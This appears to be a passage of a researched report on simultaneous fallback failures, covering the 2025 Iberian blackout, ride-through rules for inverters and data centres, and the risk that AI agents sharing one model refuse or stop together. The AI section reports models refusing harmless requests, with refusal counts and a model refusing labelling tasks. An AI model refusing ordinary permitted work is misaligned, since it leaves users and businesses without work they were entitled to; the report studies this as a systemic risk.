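The grid survived in the earlier cases, but on 28 April 2025 it collapsed across mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E (2026) calls this the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

Rising voltage can cause a cascade of disconnections even without a shortage of power. Lightly loaded transmission lines push the voltage up, and generators can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. When a generator disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the lines that carried its output become more lightly loaded. Both effects can raise the voltage enough that other equipment disconnects to protect itself.

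The losses began at 12:32:57 with 355 MW of wind and solar power in the province of Granada. Spain and Portugal lost all their supply within about 90 seconds of the first disconnections, according to Digital Substation, and it took 16 hours to restore Spain and 12 to restore Portugal. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* notes that no earlier blackout in continental Europe had involved a cascade of generators disconnecting as the voltage rose.

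Many rooftop inverters also shut down on overvoltage that day, according to data the expert panel obtained from manufacturers. A reposted news report, World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, adds that such inverters can face high voltage even when transmission voltage is within limits. An operator who watches only the transmission lines may therefore get no warning.

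The disconnections spread the failure, but they were only one of several causes. ENTSO-E's (2026) summary of the final report also lists oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and differences in how generators regulated voltage. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. Looser settings might have slowed the cascade, but if nothing brings the voltage down, equipment eventually has to disconnect to avoid damage.

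### From disconnection to ride-through

The main fix was to require equipment to stay connected during a short disturbance, which engineers call *ride-through*. IEEE 1547, the US standard for small generators on local distribution lines, shows the change. The 2003 edition required systems of 30 kilowatts or less to stop feeding in power within 0.16 seconds if the frequency rose above 60.5 Hz or fell below 59.3 Hz. This rule reflected the view that small generators should disconnect when something went wrong, so that they did not interfere with the utility's own protection.

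The 2018 edition reversed this. A generator must now stay connected for almost five minutes at frequencies down to 57 Hz, and reduce its output when the frequency is too high. It may still disconnect as a fallback if the disturbance is more extreme or lasts longer. ENTSO-E described a similar change in Europe, where new small generators must be able to operate between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz.

Data centres are now going through the same process. PJM compares them to wind and solar inverters, which once disconnected during minor disturbances, and for which it approved voluntary guidelines in 2019. NERC issued recommendations on large loads in September 2025. In May 2026 it issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which listed actions grid companies had to take. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves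 Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that planners should obtain each site's protection settings and study how the site would respond to a fault.

Grid operators had lacked this information. An earlier version of the alert, NERC (2026), acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the losses. NERC examined about 33,000 MW of operating data centres and found that grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of that capacity would behave during a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. Without that prediction, an operator can't estimate how much demand would disconnect at once, however well each site has tested its own backup.

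On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes a draft that would apply to sites of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts. But according to PJM, this first phase will not set minimum ride-through requirements, which NERC expects to add in 2027.

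On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to approve ride-through rules for computing loads of 50 MW or more (PJM, 2026). The rules would apply from January 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. Texas has also begun to apply mandatory rules, according to *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (Bell, 2026).

PJM serves about 10 GW of these large computing loads and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. If the same proportion disconnected in 2030 as on 22 July 2026, the grid would lose around 15 GW of load at once.

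### Did the repairs work?

Germany's retrofit gave inverters different settings, so they can no longer all disconnect at once when the frequency reaches 50.2 Hz. The kind of blackout that the 2011 study warned of has not happened, but this is weak evidence that the retrofit worked, because no such blackout had happened before it either. The arithmetic in the table is a better argument.

In North America, engineers fixed one cause of simultaneous disconnections and then found others. After the Blue Cut fire, the manufacturer of the affected inverters made them wait before acting on a frequency reading. In October 2017, another fire caused faults in southern California, and about 900 MW of solar power was lost. This time the inverters had reacted to voltage, and NERC's investigators found no shutdowns due to false frequency readings.

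Similar losses have continued. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* covers a widespread loss of solar power in Utah in April 2023. WECC, which oversees reliability in the western states, lists four more events between March and June 2024 in its *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*. In the largest, on 25 March, 28 generating units lost a total of 1,046 MW. In all four, the grid's own protection had cleared the original fault correctly.

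These events do not show that the 2018 edition of IEEE 1547 failed. It covers small generators on distribution lines, while many of the plants in these events are large and feed the transmission grid under other rules. It also applies to new equipment, and an inverter may keep its original settings for well over a decade. The western grid also had much more solar power in 2024 than in 2016, so a loss of about 1,000 MW was a smaller share of the total. Even so, eight years of reports, alerts and voluntary guidelines had not stopped large groups of plants from disconnecting during ordinary faults.

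### What staying connected costs the device

The cost for a solar inverter is low. Most of the German expense was for sending a technician to each site, and an inverter that reduces its output for a few minutes a year loses hardly any income. The conflict with the original purpose of disconnecting is more serious. An inverter that tolerates unusual voltages and frequencies is less able to detect that a fault has cut it off from the grid, and may keep a line live when it should not. ENTSO-E noted in 2014 that engineers were looking for better ways to detect this while they widened the limits.

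Data centres have more to lose, because their cooling equipment is as sensitive to voltage as their computers, and an outage can cost an owner far more than the electricity. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect the technical limits of data centre equipment and not single out one industry. The first point is fair and affects what a ride-through rule should require.

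But a battery UPS can carry the computers through a 60-millisecond dip and then return the load to the grid. This is somewhat riskier for the owner, because the batteries have to absorb several dips before the site moves to its generators, and will have less charge left if the grid then fails. Sites with rotary UPS systems, which use a flywheel and a diesel engine, face a bigger change because staff typically have to return the load to the grid by hand.

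The sites also have to avoid reconnecting at the same time. NERC warned that large loads could cause problems if they reconnect in an uncontrolled way, and recommended that operators' agreements with them limit how fast each site returns. PJM has left such limits for later. It says its proposed ride-through rules would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if data centres had followed them. That is plausible, but no one has yet seen a fleet of data centres ride through a comparable fault under those rules.

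## Could AI agents that share a model refuse or stop together?

There appears to be no documented case of AI agents causing large-scale harm by refusing or stopping together, but the conditions for one exist. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as answering customers, checking insurance claims or writing code. Most owners rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so thousands of agents with unrelated owners can depend on the same model. When the model refuses a request or the provider's service fails to respond, a typical agent stops and leaves the task to a person. This works as long as people have only a few such tasks to take over.

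Provider outages are well documented, and so is the tendency of different models to make the same mistakes. Serious harm from many agents stopping at once is still a projection, based largely on events on roads, in markets and on power grids.

### The outages of November 2026

In less than a week in November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, the US air traffic network, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that most of the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, and that the US government saw no sign of a link. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the air traffic failure began when a router replacement overloaded the system, and that it stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase blamed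 a software bug. None of the published causes involves AI agents refusing or stopping.

Microsoft's outage comes closest to the mechanism, though it did not involve AI. According to the company's explanation, summarised in UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026), a software bug, extra load from rerouted Teams traffic and a temporary shortage of capacity together overloaded the servers that carry requests to Microsoft 365. Rerouting traffic is normally a remedy, but here it added to the overload. At one point more than 80 per cent of the servers in the affected gateway were unavailable.

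The software executive T.J. Marlin told the Los Angeles Times, in *'It's not fine'* (2026), that it was "statistically improbable" for so many failures to be pure coincidence, and suggested a shared supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI. But people noticed the cluster only after it had happened, and nobody can calculate how improbable it was without knowing how often large organisations have outages. Senator Mark Warner offered a more specific explanation, that AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that many organisations have to patch their systems at the same time. That would be a common cause, but the outages would come from maintenance teams' work rather than from agents stopping.

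### What could stop many agents at once?

A provider outage is the simplest way agents that share a model could stop together. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre that also affected companies renting capacity there. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* describes Anthropic as a tenant of a SpaceX data centre, so a link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible but unconfirmed.

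Providers can also share a supplier that their customers never see, so an owner who pays for two AI models may still lose both at once. Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of the world's web traffic, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that disrupted ChatGPT, X, Spotify and many others. IBTimes UK's *Banks, Shopify, Zoom Hit Again* (2025) reports a second outage on 5 December, which lasted about 25 minutes and took down the websites of several banks and Indian stockbrokers.

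A provider may also withdraw a model. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended everyone's access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with a US government order that cited national security, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 came back after nearly three weeks, according to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026). The suspension shows that every agent on a model can lose it for a reason unrelated to its own work. It is a poor guide to how much harm withdrawing a model that had been in use for a year would do, because Fable 5 had been available for only about three days and few businesses can have come to depend on it.

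A change to a safety filter is harder to notice, because the provider still responds. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic automatically sent some coding and debugging tasks to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. A stricter filter could also make every agent on a model start refusing a certain kind of request on the same day, even though no owner had changed anything. There is no documented case of such a change stopping agents on a large scale.

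Agents that share a model could also refuse together when a single input reaches many of them at once, such as a news report about a chemical attack that hundreds of trading or customer-service agents have to read. If the model treats the text as dangerous, they may all refuse it. The documented examples are very small. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify examples, and the model refused in five instances, which left gaps in the data. A few missing labels do little harm in a research project, but if fraud-checking agents at hundreds of companies refused at once, staff could be left with far more cases than they could review.

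### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Using several models protects against a shared failure only if the models fail on different inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models' answers on two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

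Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average was 60 per cent. On the larger leaderboard, the average was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random choice.

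Two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more often. On Helm, the fitted equation predicts 60 per cent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 per cent if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. A careful buyer who chooses two accurate models from different companies as main and backup may therefore get a pair whose errors are unusually alike.

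Buyers also can't always tell which models are related. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

The study's second part looked at decisions closer to refusals. Twenty models scored 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and the researchers simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, the chance of all 20 rejecting a given person would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. If all 20 used one model, they would rank everyone identically, and three-quarters of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With 20 different models, about 20 per cent of applicants got none. Using different models removed most of the shared rejection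 but left far more than independent decisions would have. Some of the remaining shared rejection was legitimate, since a few applicants may have suited none of the jobs.

Correlated decisions did help some applicants. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model. The strongest candidates could choose among several offers, and the firms they turned down made offers to others. That benefit depends on firms moving on to other applicants, whereas a customer whose request every agent refuses has nobody else to ask.

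### What test questions leave out

These figures describe model errors, and concluding from them that agents would stop together requires several more inferences. The agreement rate excludes questions that only one model got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions. Both are wrong on 4 per cent of questions if their errors are independent, and on 20 per cent if they fail on exactly the same questions. If they agree on 60 per cent of the questions both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer to 2.4 per cent of all questions in the first case and 12 per cent in the second.

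A wrong answer also isn't a fallback, because an agent that makes a mistake usually carries on, which may be worse than stopping. All the models on the leaderboards answer the same questions, whereas working agents receive different tasks at different times. Two agents that would both refuse a certain document do no joint harm if one reads it in March and the other in June. Most of the models in the study are out of date, and nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of working agents.

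*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives newer figures on refusals, from six models tested on 7,664 prompts from public refusal tests. Of these prompts, 5,914 were labelled harmless, but many of those were presumably written to look suspicious, so the refusal rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

| Model | Refusals written by the model | Requests blocked by the provider's filter |
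|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 790 | 794 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,990 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,029 | 146 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,599 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,344 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 928 | 19 |

Half of Opus 5's refusals came from a filter that screens requests before they reach the model, and 517 of the 794 blocked prompts were labelled harmless. A provider could change such a filter without changing the model, so an owner who tests only the model may miss half of the cases in which an agent stops.

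The models clearly have different thresholds for refusing, since Haiku 4.5 wrote more than twice as many refusals as Opus 5 or Gemini 3 Flash. But the totals don't show whether they refused the same prompts. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have about 270 refusals in common if they refused independently, and 1,029 if Haiku refused every prompt that Sol did. An owner who wants to use one as a backup for the other needs to know which number is closer to the actual overlap.

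We can't tell from identical wording whether agents that share a model would refuse together. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that 72 per cent of GPT-4o's 144 shortest refusals used exactly the same sentence, but a model can give the same apology for many unrelated reasons. Newer models vary their wording more, but they don't necessarily vary more in what they refuse.

### How a backup can spread an outage

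When a provider fails, many agents have a second fallback, which is to send the request to another provider. This is a sensible precaution for one owner. Suppose provider A normally answers 600 requests a second, and provider B answers 400 but can handle 700. If A fails, B can take on half of A's load. If all of A's customers switch, B receives 1,000 requests a second and has to turn 300 away, including some from its own customers, who had no problem until then.

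Automatic retries make this worse. If each agent tries up to three times, B receives about 2,100 attempts a second and still answers only 700. That assumes rejecting an attempt takes B no work. If a rejection takes a quarter as much work as an answer, rejecting three attempts at each of the 1,000 requests could use up B's whole capacity.

The overload can also outlast its cause. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, called this a *metastable failure*. A system runs close to its limit, a trigger overloads it briefly, and the overload then creates enough extra work to sustain itself after the trigger has gone. The conference slides of Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), for *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give an example:

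1. A service that can answer 1,000 requests a second receives 700.
2. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600. Some requests take too long, and the senders try again.
3. The retries double the load to 1,400.
4. The interference ends and capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and senders keep retrying.

After the disturbance, the service fails under the same 700 requests a second that it could handle before. To recover, its operators usually have to reject requests until the backlog clears. Waymo's queue in the 2025 blackout could not grow larger than the fleet, because waiting cars sent no further requests. Software agents that retry can each add several requests, so their queue can grow larger than the fleet.

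Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. The outages lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours, and retries sustained more than half of them. The researchers also attributed at least four of 15 major Amazon outages in a decade to metastable failure. The reports were often vague, and the researchers had to use their judgement in some cases. The cloud engineer Marc Brooker (2021) thought that Bronson and colleagues overstated how new the idea was, since control engineers and hospital planners had long known of similar problems. If anything, that history makes the mechanism more credible.

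AI providers have had several related failures. In December 2024 a new monitoring service made every machine in OpenAI's computing clusters perform a demanding operation at the same time. These thousands of operations overwhelmed the control systems, and the outage lasted four hours, according to the company's account, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. On 23 July 2026 a supplier's network fault disrupted ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) reported that after service had begun to recover, the supplier's automatic defence against malicious traffic caused a second wave of disruption, which lasted until the afternoon. The company has not explained why the defence acted, but a rush of returning users can look like an attack.

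In another incident, an OpenAI service used up shared capacity by repeatedly opening new connections, and the coding tool Codex wrongly rejected users' requests with an error code that normally means "too many requests". A well-designed agent slows down when it receives that code. Here it would have slowed down because of a fault in another service, much as the Californian inverters disconnected because of a false frequency reading.

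It is much less clear whether customers switching between AI providers have ever overloaded one. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all failed within a few hours. Denar.mk's *AI апокалипса?* reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity displayed messages about overload, while Claude showed a general software error. Users leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, or a fault in something the three services shared might have caused the failures, but the reports don't establish either explanation. In September 2026, people on X similarly guessed that users of Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT. OpenAI's routing error better explains how that outage began, though a rush of users could have contributed to the second period of errors that the company recorded.

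In *Avoiding Fallback in Distributed Systems*, Amazon's Jacob Gabrielson objects more generally to backups of this kind, because code that runs only in an emergency is hard to test and can hide faults for months or years. His main example is from 2001, when each of Amazon's web servers kept a local store of delivery times and queried a central database if the store failed. One server doing this was harmless, but the stores on all the servers failed at about the same time, and the direct queries locked up the database. The website went down, followed by warehouses that relied on the same database. Gabrielson prefers backups that carry real work every day, which would show whether an agent's prompts still work on a second model. But a backup provider that reliably handles 5 per cent of one owner's requests might not be able to handle everyone's.

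### Do AI traders follow one another?

Researchers have tested correlated AI behaviour most directly in financial markets. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, published at the US Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) ran a classic herding experiment on language models. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and then decides whether to trade. People often ignore their own clue and copy the others. The models relied more on their private clues than people had, and so herded less. But the researchers could get them to herd when it was rational by explicitly instructing them to maximise profit.

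This is good news about imitation, but a shared model also creates a risk that agents will sell together without copying one another. The experiment deliberately gave participants different clues, while real trading agents that read the same news with the same model may independently reach the same conclusion. In the 2010 crash, the market makers likewise reacted to the same prices without needing to follow one another.

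In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market and instructed each agent to play a role, such as value investor or market maker. The agents consistently kept to their roles. This suggests that agents running on one model can take opposite sides of a trade if their owners give them different strategies. It also means that agents with similar instructions may act alike, which Lopez-Lira says could destabilize markets.

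Regulators' warnings go further than the experiments. In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, an international coordinating body for financial regulators, said that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated, and so amplify market stress. It listed dependence on a few suppliers as a separate weakness. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act in the same way under stress. Both warnings were about what could happen. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, firms reported that only 2 per cent of their uses of AI made decisions fully autonomously, so the warnings had little to apply to at the time. The survey is now old, and agents have become much more capable since.

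### Do prompts, data and owners make agents different enough?

Agents that share a model may be less alike than solar inverters that share a setting, because their owners give them different instructions, data and tasks. For example, a request that causes a bank's agent to stop may never reach a hospital's agent.

Evidence on refusals supports part of this. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request, and varied how firmly the prompt demanded an answer. When models had to judge whether a text was offensive, they refused much more often under the looser prompts, up to 74 per cent of the time for one version of Llama 2. An owner with a firmly worded prompt could therefore get answers from a model that refuses another owner. But when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the wording made almost no difference.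 The models in the study are also several generations old.

Identical agents don't always act the same way, because language models choose their words partly at random. The 2026 refusal study retested each model four more times on the harmless prompts it had refused, and put prompts that drew both refusals and answers in a separate category. A shared trigger of this borderline kind would stop only some of the agents, like the partial shocks in the binomial failure rate model.

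But two other studies suggest that owners who vary their prompts get less variety than they might expect, though neither measured refusals. According to Kim and colleagues' review, Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that code written by a single model varies less than the human-written code it learned from, and that changing the prompt or the amount of randomness did not solve this. Wenger and Kenett found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another far more than people's do.

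How much these differences help depends on the trigger. They help most with a single awkward input, which some agents will refuse, others will answer and many will never see. They help less against a stricter filter, which applies to every owner's requests, though owners in unrelated businesses may send nothing that it blocks. They make no difference in an outage or when a model is withdrawn, because an agent's instructions have no effect without a working model. Nearly all the documented interruptions have been outages, so the objection is strongest against the trigger with the least evidence, the single awkward input.

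## How can a fallback be designed so that a whole fleet can use it?

A fault in one agent needs a different fallback from a condition that affects every agent. If one car's camera breaks, the car should leave service, because the rest of the fleet can carry its passengers. If a power cut darkens every traffic signal in a district, there are no unaffected cars to take over. It is then usually better for all the cars to keep moving slowly than for them all to stop.

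Some web services already make this distinction. A load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers, regularly runs a health check on each server and stops sending requests to any that fail. Route 53, a service for directing internet traffic from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, makes an exception when every server looks unhealthy. It then treats them all as healthy and keeps using them. LiteLLM, a program that distributes requests among AI models, has the same exception. AWS also lets users of its load balancers set a threshold so that the exception can apply before every server has failed. Servers that fail a check can sometimes still answer users, and if they can't, the requests would have failed anyway.

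### Telling one agent's fault from a shared condition

In the earlier beta-factor example, each of 800 agents has a 0.001 probability of entering fallback in a given hour, and a tenth of that probability comes from a cause that affects them all. An agent that knows only its own state should guess that the fault is its own, and it will be right nine times in ten. But when the common cause occurs, all 800 agents guess wrong in the same hour.

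An agent needs only one more observation to correct the guess. If one particular neighbour is in fallback in the same hour, the probability of a common cause rises from 10 per cent to about 99 per cent, because two given agents would have independent faults in the same hour less than once in a million hours. The agents therefore need a way to observe one another that still works after the fault. A car that has lost its phone connection could look for other cars with flashing hazard lights, or listen for those cars on short-range radio. An operator can count how many cars have stopped responding.

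The type of health check that fails also helps show whether a fault is limited to one server. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* distinguishes liveness checks, which test whether a server responds at all; local health checks, which test its own software and disks; and dependency health checks, which test whether it can reach other services. A failed local check probably means the server itself is at fault, but if a dependency check fails, every server that uses the same service may be failing it too.

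The software company Cloudsoft describes a system whose design ignored this difference. Its database became very slow under heavy load. Each server's health check required a response from the database, so the load balancer removed servers that were working properly, and the whole application became unavailable for a few minutes. With no users to serve, the database recovered, the servers passed their checks, and the cycle began again. Staff received no alert because the site had to be down for 15 minutes to trigger one, and each cycle was shorter than that.

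Mistaking an agent's own fault for a shared one is also dangerous. Cui, summarising an article by the Amazon engineer David Yanacek, explains that many load balancers send each request to the server with the fewest in progress. A broken server that rejects requests instantly always has few in progress, so it can receive more requests than the healthy ones. Similarly, a car might mistake a dirty camera for fog and keep driving. A server wrongly left in service loses some requests, but the car may hit someone, so it should drive only as fast as its working sensors can support.

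### Spreading the switch over time

If 800 agents each wait a random time of up to ten minutes before reconnecting to a server, it receives about 1.3 requests a second instead of 800 in one second. The agents wait five minutes on average. The maximum wait has to be long enough for whatever the agents share to keep up. The 20 human helpers in the earlier example together answer 20 requests a minute, so ten minutes would be too short for them, and the 800 requests would have to be spread over at least 40 minutes.

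Random delays suit actions that can wait, such as reconnecting or returning to service, but not emergency braking. Designers can instead give agents different thresholds, as Germany did with its solar inverters, so that a small disturbance affects only some of them. Agents that trigger early enter fallback more often than they need to, and agents that trigger late run closer to their limits.

Different thresholds help most when each agent that switches to its fallback relieves the condition that triggered the switch, as when inverters shut off because the grid has too much power. When each switch makes the condition worse, as in a power shortage, evenly spread thresholds can produce a complete cascade like the one in Granovetter's imaginary crowd. Different thresholds also don't help when a sudden event, such as a total loss of the network, passes every threshold at once.

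### Reducing service without stopping

A graded fallback reduces an agent's activity in proportion to the problem. Suppose fog limits a car's view to 10 metres. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it can drive at about 28 kilometres an hour and still stop before hitting a stationary object that comes into view. The permitted speed falls to zero as visibility does, so the fallback still includes a full stop for cars that need one.

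Driving slowly requires more working equipment than stopping does. It also requires more verification, because engineers have to show that the car is safe at every speed, not only at rest. On a motorway, a slow car may also be in danger from faster traffic behind. The method is therefore most useful on city streets, where drivers are least surprised by slow cars and stopping would cause the most obstruction.

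Many agents could provide a reduced service without the network if their designers prepared for it. A talk at Conf42 (2021), a software engineering conference, recommends that when a service a component depends on has failed, the component should give a predetermined answer if it can't produce a fresh one. A robotaxi could likewise rely on a stored rule at traffic lights that have lost power, as Waymo's cars now do more often in a blackout. However, a stored rule can become outdated.

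Removing unnecessary triggers is easier. AWS warns that including a non-essential service in a health check can make that service critical and widen the effects of its failure. Similarly, a car that can reach the kerb without remote advice doesn't need to stop in the lane when it loses contact with its advisers.

### Getting out of the way

A car that leaves the lane before it stops doesn't block the cars behind it. To do this reliably, it has to make sure in advance that it can reach a suitable place to stop. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Plan Constrained Model Predictive Control*, call a related property "backup plan safety", the ability to complete an alternative mission if the main one fails. Their controller plans towards the main destination and the alternatives at the same time, and considers both when choosing its next move. They demonstrated it in simulations of an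 aircraft and a ground vehicle. A robotaxi using this method might take a slightly longer route because that route has more places to pull over.

*Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022) adds a short preparatory manoeuvre before the backup controller takes over. The drone can then recover from more situations than the backup controller could alone, but the result depends heavily on the manoeuvre's timing. A car could similarly steer towards the kerb before braking.

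However, free kerb space is also a shared resource. Ten cars might each plan to use the same lay-by, which has room for three. Any one of these plans would work on its own, but seven will fail if all the cars stop at once. A fleet therefore has to check its members' backup plans against one another or keep enough space free for every car.

### Fewer agents in one place, and fewer alike

An operator can also limit how many cars work on a street. In the 2019 traffic model, three stopped cars in each lane have a 22 per cent chance of closing a two-lane road one kilometre long, and six in each lane have a 64 per cent chance. A limit of three cars per lane would therefore reduce this risk, but passengers would wait longer where demand is highest. If two companies each keep to that limit on the same road, there may be six cars per lane, with a 64 per cent chance of closing the road if both fleets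 stop together. Only someone with authority over both companies can limit the total number of cars.

Running different software in different parts of the fleet limits how many agents one bug can affect. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars is split equally between two versions, and each version is as likely as a single shared version to have a fault that stops every car using it. The fleet then has twice as many mass stops on average, but each involves 400 cars instead of 800. If harm grows with the square of the number stopped, the expected harm falls by half. But if 50 stopped cars are enough to lock the district, the expected number of lockups doubles. The operator also has to develop and test two programs, and gains less experience with each. Both versions can still fail together if they use the same phone network or map.

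Lastly, a coordinator can set when each agent acts, as a trading halt does when it gives everyone the same restart time. This can prevent a crowd of agents from all going or all waiting, but it adds a component they all depend on. Each agent therefore needs a further fallback for when the coordinator stops responding. If that fallback is to stop and wait, a coordinator failure can make the whole fleet stop at once, which is the problem the coordinator was meant to prevent.

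### What engineers can prove about a group

The Simplex proof is hard to extend from one machine to a group because choices that are safe for each agent may be unsafe in combination. Suppose two cars approach a crossing. Either can safely go if the other waits, so each could reasonably choose to go, but they collide if both do. *Automatic Generation of Communication Requirements for Enforcing Multi-Agent Safety* (2018) analyses this hazard and describes it as every agent believing that it is the leader and expecting the others to follow.

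*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* solves this by dividing the responsibility equally. Each agent has its own complex controller, simple controller and monitor, and uses only its own state and those of its neighbours. If two robots together must reduce their closing speed by 2 metres per second, each simple controller must provide at least half of that reduction. Neither robot needs information about the other's decision. The drawback is that this rules out some safe combinations, such as one robot braking hard while the other carries on.

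For robots that must not collide, the monitor uses the condition

distance − (closing speed)² / 4a ≥ minimum distance

where a is the greatest acceleration of one robot. The squared term is the distance the pair needs to stop closing if both brake fully. In one experiment, a was 5, each robot's top speed was 2.5 and the minimum distance was 2. Two robots approaching head-on at full speed therefore had to be at least 3.25 apart. The monitor switches slightly earlier, to allow for the worst that both robots could do before the next check.

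The experiment simulated 15 robots moving as a flock for 50 seconds. With an ordinary flocking program, robots repeatedly came too close to one another before the flock settled at about 40 seconds. With the distributed architecture, they always kept the minimum distance and settled at about 18 seconds. The simple controllers were in control for only 2.47 per cent of the time on average. In another simulation, four inverters on a small power grid kept their voltages within limits for two seconds. An inverter's fallback adjusted its voltage without disconnecting it, so the others did not have to take over its work.

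The proof holds for any mixture of agents in normal operation and fallback, a guarantee the single-agent proof lacks. It requires every agent to use the architecture, start in a recoverable state and sense its neighbours accurately. It covers only the stated safety limits and leaves completing the task to the complex controller, so a flock that stopped forever with enough space between its members would satisfy the theorem.

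### Backup plans that fit together

Aircraft with fixed wings can't stop and wait, so Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Multi-Agent gatekeeper*, designed a group fallback that keeps them moving. One aircraft, the leader, follows a path that a computer has checked in advance for obstacles. The others fly in formation beside it and can always fall back by joining its path at a safe spacing. A follower updates its plan as follows:

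1. It receives the current plans of all the other aircraft.
2. It drafts a new plan, in which it flies in formation until a chosen moment and then joins the leader's path.
3. It checks the whole draft, including the backup, against the obstacles and the other aircraft's plans.
4. If the draft passes, the follower adopts it. Otherwise it keeps its previous plan, which has already passed the same checks.

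The followers can all use their backups at the same time because each has already allowed for the others' backups. In 100 simulated flights with one leader, two followers and 25 randomly placed obstacles, none of the aircraft collided. Two standard control methods avoided collisions in 68 and 22 per cent of the flights. When those methods could find no solution, the researchers relaxed the required distance between aircraft, which helps to explain why they had more collisions. The more successful of the two kept a tighter formation than the new method, with an average error of 4.32 compared with 6.32. Three real quadcopters later flew through a narrow gate in single file five times without a collision, using plans calculated beforehand.

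The proof assumes that messages arrive without delay and that only one aircraft plans at a time, which in practice means giving each aircraft a time slot. Every aircraft also needs a valid plan at the start, and Vielmetti and colleagues acknowledge that finding one for each may be impossible in a large group. Because backups share the leader's path, an unexpected obstacle on one stretch would make every backup that uses that stretch fail at once.

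### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known proof about cars in traffic is in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology. Their rules, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, turn ideas such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken" into exact distances and required responses.

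For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

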